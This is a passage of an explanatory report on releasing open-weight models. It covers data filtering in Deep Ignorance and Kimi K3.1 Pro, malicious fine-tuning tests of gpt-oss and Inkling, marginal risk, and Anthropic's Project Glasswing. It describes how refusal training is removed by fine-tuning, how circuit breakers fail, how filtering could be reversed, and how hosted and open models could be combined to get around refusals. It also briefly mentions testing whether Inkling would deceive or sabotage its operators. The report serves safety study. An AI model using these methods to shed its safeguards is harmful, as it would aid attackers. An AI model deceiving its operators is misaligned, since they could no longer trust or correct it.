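The objection is that publication helps attackers more than it helps these defenders, because old copies still have the flaw. The same objection applies to downloadable filters.

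The strength of this argument depends on whose copy of the model the attacker wants to misuse. Somebody who wants forbidden answers can remove the refusal training from their own copy, so a published jailbreak saves them little trouble. A jailbreak is more useful against a chatbot run by a bank or a hospital, but the operator also has a strong reason to install a defence and can't do so without hearing of the flaw. A finder can reduce the remaining risk by warning the large hosts first, then publicly listing the affected versions and describing the defence without releasing the working prompt.

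This reply is much weaker for memorised personal data, because the people harmed by a leak are neither the model's developer nor its users and cannot install a fix. In 2023 the danger was limited because the researchers confirmed passages by finding them in text already collected from the web. If a hospital released an open-weight model trained on patients' records, a published extraction method would help anyone with a copy of the model read those records. The finder should still tell the hospital and the patients that the model leaks, but would have good reason never to publish the method.

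## Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hazardous material before training

A hospital could avoid that kind of leak by leaving patients' records out of the training data, because a model cannot repeat text it was not trained on. Some developers of open-weight models take the same approach to dangerous skills, removing material on subjects such as biological weapons or hacking before training. This is usually called data filtering.

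### What an attacker has to put back

Fine-tuning can undo refusal training within a few dozen steps because the knowledge is still in the model, and the attacker only has to stop the model from refusing. (Each step adjusts the weights slightly, based on a small batch of text.) If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, but Casper and colleagues report that this is difficult. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from trillions of words or parts of words. A developer who plans to publish the weights therefore has good reason to remove hazardous material from the data before pretraining begins, as in security by design.

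Stability AI tried this with images, using an automatic filter to remove adult pictures from the training set for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. The filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 about two weeks later. The filtering also had no effect on the copies of version 1 that people already had. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

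### Filtering 410 million documents

By 2025 several large developers had mentioned filtering the text they used to train language models, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how well such filtering works. (This is Kyle O'Brien, not the O'Brien who proposed the reporting system for dual-use capabilities.) Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK's AI Security Institute.

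Deep Ignorance tested its models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, rather than on real instructions for weapons. The test covers biology that is close to weapons research but fairly harmless in itself. One question asks which viruses are good at carrying genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a doctor working on gene therapy would also want to know.

The full filter works in three steps:

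1. A language model reads 15,231 scientific papers on the hazardous topics and lists technical terms that rarely appear in general text. After a second check, 6,178 terms remain.
2. Software searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training set, and in pretraining this was 91.58% of the total.
3. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to be hazardous. The software removes those above a threshold.

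In their strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the optional third step and discarded every document that contained two or more of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million, and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage, which uses more scientific and instructional text.

Most of the discarded documents were probably harmless. The terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so the word list could easily remove an ordinary article about vaccine research. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier and removed only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, they removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. By that measure, the word list alone discarded about eight other documents for each one that was probably hazardous. They accepted this because they preferred removing too much to missing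 hazardous material.

Building and running the full filter took 0.83% as much computation as training a model. Fixing a poor filter can take more. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover the filter's flaws until the end of a long training run, and may then have to repeat the run. A developer who finds a gap in a hosted service's safety filter only has to retrain the filter.

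### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, all on the same amount of text. They also had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%. For one version, they removed every question that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. For the other, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

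The table compares the unfiltered model with two filtered ones. For the model in the last column, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage so that harmless ones could stay.

| Test | No filter | Word list only | Word list, with classifier in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
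| General knowledge (MMLU, 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology, but it's impossible to tell how much from the scores.

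Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The word list alone lowered the general knowledge score by 1.7 points, and adding the classifier recovered nearly all of that. The higher average in the last column is weak evidence that filtering improves a model, because most of the gain comes from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

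O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on two passes through 24,453 papers about the hazardous topics, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training had withstood.

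One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when a hazardous subject comes up. It initially suppressed the biology better than filtering did on the multiple-choice questions, but it soon stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. An ordinary company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore accidentally remove a safeguard.

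An attack of 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two powerful processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the training material to be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and real weapons knowledge would take more expertise to collect.

That is a reasonable argument, but the $200,000 probably overstates the obstacle. The money also paid for tests an attacker could skip, and the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out, as a precaution. Any developer who filters data ends up with a similar collection, sorted by subject, and someone who stole it would have much of the material needed to reverse the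 filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a filtered model false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed the results into the final stage of training. The false papers slowed later attacks slightly at best, and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that even wrong papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

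### Facts supplied during use

A filtered model can still use hazardous facts that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Someone who downloads a model could supply such facts by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search engine.

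Circuit breaking helped here, because a model with both protections had trouble using the abstract. Every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested, including this combination, failed when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

They argue that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the answer is a single fact in one abstract, but less so when it is spread over thirty papers that a novice would struggle to understand, because explaining and combining difficult texts is much of what people use language models for.

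This weakness can be useful in a hosted model. A developer could train the model without the hazardous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory would then get full answers, while users without access to the database would get very little from the same model.

### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering has not always worked. When other researchers removed toxic or generally harmful text from the training data, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because rudeness and obedience don't depend on precise facts. A model can pick up an insulting tone almost anywhere, whereas a particular laboratory technique may appear in only a few documents.

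Filtering has a mixed record even for scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues report successes with whole fields of science but failures with narrower topics, and they cite a test in which filtering the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss proved ineffective. They find the differences hard to explain because developers seldom publish how much data they removed.

Model size could matter too. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small and not especially capable. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model, provides some evidence, but about hacking rather than biology.

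### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking lessons

Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as a hosted model and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It places the model in the three-trillion-parameter class, which makes it over 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The security company CrowdStrike had already said that hackers used an open-weight DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in Business Standard.

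Moonshot removed hacking material from two parts of its training process and kept the general programming material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The first part was the text for mid-training, the same kind of late stage in which O'Brien and colleagues used more scientific documents. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Some of Moonshot's tasks had involved looking for software vulnerabilities.

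It then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions. The Indian Express reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the other version scored 90.5%. The filtering therefore doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

The predecessor scored 33% on the same test, according to Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI. Without filtering, the new generation would have gained 57.5 points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Colville reports Moonshot's explanation that better programming data in general had also made the model better at hacking.

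These are Moonshot's figures, and The Indian Express noted that nobody had independently verified them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had earlier tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Running K3.1 Pro on the same test would show how much of the improvement Moonshot reported also appears in independent testing.

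Moonshot published the weights on 5 November, a day later than promised, according to Colville. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported that K3.1 Pro refused none of its questions on safety grounds. It also gave the model the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model.

Moonshot had said that it did not want to publish weights for a model better at hacking than any other. It could claim to have kept to this, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored three points higher on one important cybersecurity test. But this is a weak standard for judging marginal risk, because Mythos 5 is hosted and Anthropic would close a criminal's account. That criminal would have to use a model that anyone can download, and K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than the other downloadable models Artificial Analysis had tested.

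### Is biology easier to filter than hacking?

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering erased between about two-fifths and all of the models' advantage over random guessing, depending on the test and the filter. Filtering lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by only about a tenth.

There is also good reason to expect such a difference. A model can write essays, translate and do accounts without knowing how a particular virus spreads. But programmers and attackers both need the skill at issue in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, which is reading code and finding its flaws. Casper and colleagues therefore treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defence.

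Hacking skills may also be easier to restore, because software can often check whether an attack on a program has worked. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could therefore let the model practise on vulnerable programs and reinforce its successes, without collecting any texts on hacking. A model can't practise most biology this way, because somebody has to carry out the experiment.

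Still, the comparison is rough. *Deep Ignorance* mostly tested whether models knew certain facts, whereas Moonshot tested whether a model could complete a task. A filtered model might do fairly well on a biology task that depends more on general reasoning than on rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues were also willing to discard much harmless text, while Moonshot deliberately kept its programming data. A developer could probably weaken a model's hacking skills much further by removing most of the code from its training data, but few people would then want to use the model for programming.

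The 9.5-point difference also comes from scores taken before any attacker has altered the weights. O'Brien and colleagues' most useful result was how much fine-tuning their filtered models withstood, and Moonshot's two scores don't measure that. If a few hundred steps of fine-tuning could recover the missing points, the filtering would provide little more protection than refusal training does.

Tencent, another Chinese developer, reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, according to Ding and Anderson. They don't say whether Tencent did this by filtering the training data, and they give no scores, so Hy4 can't help settle the question. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become capable of real harm. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding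 and Anderson that removing hacking material balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk.

Removing hazardous material also makes the model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that nobody else examines. A bank that downloads K3.1 Pro for this purpose gets the same weakened model as a criminal. The developer of a hosted model could offer a stronger version to the bank alone, but when the weights are public, everyone can download the same version.

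## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing a model with its safeguards removed

Before publishing the weights of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, a developer can test the effects of fine-tuning by training a private copy to comply with harmful requests and measuring what the copy can do. It may also train the copy to be better at a dangerous subject. If the results are alarming, the developer can still keep the weights on its own servers.

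OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with its safeguards removed before releasing the model in August 2025, and Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its model Inkling in 2026. Both companies then published their models' weights, largely because the altered copies seemed little more dangerous than models people could already download.

### Why OpenAI altered its own model

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice. The first delay, from June 2025, was unrelated to safety as far as the public knew. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*, chief executive Sam Altman attributed it to something "unexpected and quite amazing". In July, about a week before the new date, he announced another delay for more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him explaining that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published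 the weights on 5 August.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the main test, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They criticize the usual practice of reporting how often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests, because refusal rates describe only the version that the developer releases. In their own tests, for example, gpt-oss scored zero on detailed questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the 20% that OpenAI estimated for human experts.

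The test simulates an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI took the attacker's role, using its own best training methods. It trained one copy of the model to refuse almost nothing, with little loss of general ability, and made further versions that specialized in biology and hacking.

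Wallace and colleagues explain, under the heading "Responsible disclosure", that they published only an outline of the training and kept the altered weights private. This resembles publishing a software flaw without the exploit, but it offers less protection here because refusals are easy to remove. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people later made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards. The specialized biology training would be much harder to repeat, though.

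### Biology

OpenAI compared the altered model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a non-refusing version of its own hosted model o3. The table shows how the biology version of gpt-oss did on four tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
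| Long-form questions | Explain stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge | Choose answers that few people outside the field would know | 80% | Lower | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for procedures that aren't online | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly better |

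The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

The expert scores for tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench were calculated differently, so they are not directly comparable. The 80% for tacit knowledge is what experts would score if each answer were the one most of them chose. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also gives a tacit knowledge score of 63%, which only about a fifth of individual experts beat but every model in the comparison exceeded. The 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is likewise a score that only about a fifth of individual experts beat. Whether gpt-oss had reached expert level on tacit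 knowledge therefore depends on which of the two expert scores it is compared with.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether reducing the biology in the training data had made a difference. OpenAI had roughly halved several biological datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. That is possible, but halving a dataset may leave most of its facts in the training data. The comparison therefore doesn't show what an attacker would gain from documents that a developer had removed completely, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

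### Hacking

To test hacking, OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss on 264 security puzzles that require breaking into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text, then tested it on professional-level puzzles kept out of the training. The copy scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference could have been chance, and the copy remained three points behind o3. OpenAI also set up five simulated networks in which an attack takes several connected steps, and no model completed any of them unaided.

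The training probably achieved so little for two reasons. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. The model also failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with security knowledge.

An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model often repeats the same mistake, though, so extra attempts help less than this formula predicts. Wallace and colleagues therefore raise k to a power α before using it:

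chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Suppose p is 2% and the attacker makes 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, α is 1 and the chance of at least one success is 87%. If α is 0.5, the 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones, and the chance falls to 18%.

Wallace and colleagues estimate from their results that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles, though they call this calculation naive. They think needing that many attempts would deter an attacker who wants to go unnoticed on a live system. But someone looking for flaws in a copy of open-source code can make that many attempts without anyone noticing.

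### How OpenAI decided

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI can release a hosted model at this level behind filters and monitoring, but open weights have no such protection.

The gpt-oss model card organizes the decision around two questions:

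1. Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology and chemistry or in hacking?
2. Would its release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models?

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and answered no to the first question. OpenAI answered no to the second because on most of the biology tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to gpt-oss. The first question sets an absolute limit, while the second concerns marginal risk, the danger this release adds.

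Neither answer follows from a published number. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Without the thresholds, outsiders can check the scores but not whether the scores should have stopped the release, as the choice between expert scores of 63% and 80% shows.

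### What the outside reviewers changed

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered urgent. It added TroubleshootingBench, whose questions the model could not have seen online, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also gave the altered model more practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of skill. Several of these changes made gpt-oss more likely to appear dangerous, which made the test more convincing.

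OpenAI explained why it declined the other three urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted more tests in which the model makes several attempts and software picks the best one. OpenAI had tried this in places and expected little further gain.
- They suggested leaving ProtocolQA out of the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
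- They proposed a calculation to help show how far open models could fill in where hosted models refuse. OpenAI replied that hosted models rarely refused the harmless questions in most of its tests, so the result would reveal little about real misuse.

The last reply is a fair objection to the calculation, but it leaves the underlying question unanswered.

The reviewers also had limited room to challenge the release and could not have stopped it, although they did improve the test. OpenAI told METR to suggest only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 working days with data it could obtain, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. OpenAI asked METR to delete a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same. Petropoulos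 and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, object that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight.

### Inkling and its four outside testers

Thinking Machines, led by Mira Murati, published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026. Inkling accepts text, images and audio and has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing that model. The company published the Inkling-Small weights on 30 July.

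The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge, the ability to apply it, and a wide range of other misuse. One set paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Four organizations received early access to test particular subjects:

| Tester | Subject |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
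| FAR.AI | Hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Whether the model would deceive or sabotage its operators, and whether it could tell that it was being tested |

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking. The copies did about as well as existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those existing models already posed.

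This conclusion is harder to check than OpenAI's. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) includes no safety scores for the copies without refusals. It does include a score of 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, but that score is irrelevant once an attacker removes the refusals.

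Thinking Machines describes training copies of Inkling to comply, but unlike OpenAI, it doesn't describe training them to be better at biology or hacking. This makes its test a weaker imitation of a well-funded attacker. The difference may be small, since Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their biology gains to removing refusals and giving the model a web browser.

The company also says it considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small scored 89.5% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 87.2% for Inkling. In compressed form, Inkling-Small can run on one high-end processor, while Inkling needs four, so it could put similar capabilities within reach of more people.

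### A sequence without stop conditions

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines proposes widening access to future models in steps:

1. A limited group uses the model on the company's servers, and defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the hosted model to build tools that detect or block attacks, and vetted researchers study its internals.
3. The public gets monitored access, which lets the company see how people try to misuse the model.
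4. The company publishes the weights.

The order is flexible, and a model may never reach the last step. At each point the company would choose the most open option the evidence supports. It might later publish a model it had held back, for example if defences had improved. Hosted fine-tuning is a useful middle step because it gives users much of the freedom of open weights while the company keeps control.

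Inkling's release did not test this plan, because the company released the weights on launch day, along with fine-tuning on its Tinker service. That is consistent with the company's view that Inkling was well behind the best models, but it means there is no example of evidence from one step changing the next.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet defined the most important parts:

- what evidence would justify moving to the next step
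- how much uncertainty is acceptable
- what increase in capability or ease of use should pause the process
- how to measure whether society is ready

Thinking Machines says it will publish a more detailed framework, including stop conditions. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the company has followed its plan, because almost any decision would fit it. The company compares early access for defenders to the private period vendors get to fix a software flaw. Project Zero sets a deadline for that period, but Thinking Machines only says that its steps need to move quickly. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 tries to set out tiered conditions.

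### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Both companies relied on marginal risk. The argument for this standard is that if people can already download a model that gives criminals the same help, withholding another protects no one and deprives honest users of something useful. A developer who ignored existing models might hold back a harmless improvement in translation because of a danger that would exist anyway.

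The weakness is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 40 on a test of dangerous skill, and models start to give novices serious help at 50. Suppose developers also agree that a new model may score up to three points more than the best one available.

| Release | Best model already available | New model's score | Increase | Total increase since the start |
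|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 43 | 45 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 45 | 48 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 48 | 51 | 3 | 11 |

Each of the four releases passes, but after the fourth, anyone can download a model above the danger level. The small steps between OpenAI's versions of GPT-2 raised the same problem, but here four different companies could each take one step and truthfully claim to have added little.

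The models OpenAI used for comparison changed while it was testing gpt-oss. At first it mainly compared the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally better. Then other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI found these competitive with the altered gpt-oss and cited them in concluding that releasing gpt-oss would not advance the field significantly. An unchanged model can therefore become acceptable to release within a few weeks because other companies have released comparable ones.

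General test scores give a rough idea of how far the baseline has moved since gpt-oss was released. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% without tools in August 2025. Inkling scored 29.7% in July 2026, and another open-weight model, GLM 5.2, scored 40.1%. These scores don't measure danger, and the companies may have run the test differently. But the standard of "no worse than existing open-weight models" clearly allowed a much more capable model in 2026 than in 2025.

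Published models can also help developers build the next ones. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final phase of Inkling's training. So a release can raise the baseline even if nobody misuses it.

An absolute limit would solve part of the problem. A limit of 50 would have stopped release D, whatever its competitors had published. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk for this reason. OpenAI's question about the High level serves as such a limit, although its threshold is private. Thinking Machines says that staying behind the most dangerous models is not enough by itself, but it gives no absolute limit for Inkling.

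A limit only works if enough developers observe it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If a fifth company publishes a model that scores 55, the others protect very little by stopping at 50, and the marginal-risk argument applies again. The least cautious capable developer therefore sets the baseline. It is still sensible for a single company to consider marginal risk, but an industry that considers nothing else has no point at which to stop.

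### What a test before release can miss

If a developer sees dangerous behaviour after malicious fine-tuning, that is strong evidence that the model is dangerous. A reassuring result is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because someone else may later elicit more dangerous behaviour from the same weights.

**Stronger fine-tuning.** Training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so an attack that costs millions today may be affordable to many more people in a few years. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and left gaps. For instance, it had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

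METR points out that OpenAI's assumptions excluded the case where a biology company retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the result. The company may mean no harm, but an attacker could start from its improved model without paying for the extra training.

OpenAI gave its altered models a web browser or a command line, and little else. Other researchers had already improved results by adding software that tracks progress and divides a task among several copies of a model. Wallace and colleagues observed that the models managed time poorly and gave up early, and such software might well help with both problems without any change to the weights. The failures on the simulated networks therefore show what gpt-oss could not do with the tools it had in 2025.

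Someone could combine models by asking a stronger hosted model for help with the parts of a project that look harmless and using an open-weight model for the parts the hosted model refuses. Neither model would have to be dangerous alone. Wallace and colleagues used the version of o3 without refusals as a rough stand-in for what an attacker could get from hosted models through jailbreaks or harmless-looking questions. This gives an idea of how capable the hosted model might be, but they did not test the two together, and the best model to combine with gpt-oss may be one that didn't exist in 2025.

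Most of the biology tests also used harmless questions about laboratory work, and a good score on them doesn't prove that a novice could carry out the work. Relying on these scores could make a model look more dangerous than it is, whereas the missing training, tools and partners make it look safer. A developer can't assume that these errors cancel out.

Repeating the test after release would catch some of what the first test missed. If new tools made gpt-oss good at attacking networks, OpenAI could at least warn network operators.

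## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: access for defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at attacking software to release to the public. But the model could also help people who run and maintain software to protect it. Anthropic therefore kept the weights on its servers and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

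### What the model could do in April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

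*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was concerned mainly about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits and join these into complete attacks, and less about its ability to find flaws.

Outside tests largely supported the company's claims. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and placed the model around seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence of an advance is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often more cheaply.

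### Who received access, and on what terms

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

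At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic relaxed this rule in May, and Quartz (2026) reports that partners could then share findings and tools with regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, said the partners had asked for confidentiality. But the confidentiality rule had kept information from people who needed it. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that most financial supervisors were outside the programme and that regulators had been pressing privately for wider sharing.

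On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. The selection criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In October it merged Glasswing with a separate programme for security professionals and created three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes:

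- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Security teams, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Only organisations can apply.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government, and the existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

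The tiers differ mainly in how much Anthropic's safety filters block. Anthropic tested this by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten hacking exercises, five times each, under the filter settings for each level of access. With the public settings, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. The model succeeded in four attempts with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access.

### How the flaws reach the people who can fix them

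Glasswing partners mostly look for flaws in their own software and can fix them directly. Anthropic also scans open-source projects that other people maintain, and there it follows coordinated disclosure:

1. The model produces a list of possible flaws.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each flaw it receives, judges how serious it is and writes a report.
3. The firm or Anthropic sends the report privately to the project's maintainers, with a suggested patch where possible.
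4. Anthropic publishes the details when the disclosure period ends.

Anthropic skips the outside check for some flaws, for instance when maintainers ask for unchecked findings.

Maintainers have 90 days to fix flaws reported in 2026, and the shorter deadlines of 30 and 45 days apply from January 2027. Anthropic has generally waited 45 days after a patch exists before publishing full technical details, and this wait will fall to 30 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November the company gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws already past their deadline.

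Anthropic publishes a hash, or scrambled form, of each report before the details come out. Anyone who later gets the full report can check that it produces the same hash, which proves that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the hash. Rando and colleagues guessed the hidden words in Stable Diffusion's filter, but a whole technical report is too long to guess, so the hash doesn't reveal the flaw.

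The table's first column combines figures from the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) with a copy of its public dashboard quoted on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026). The second column comes from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

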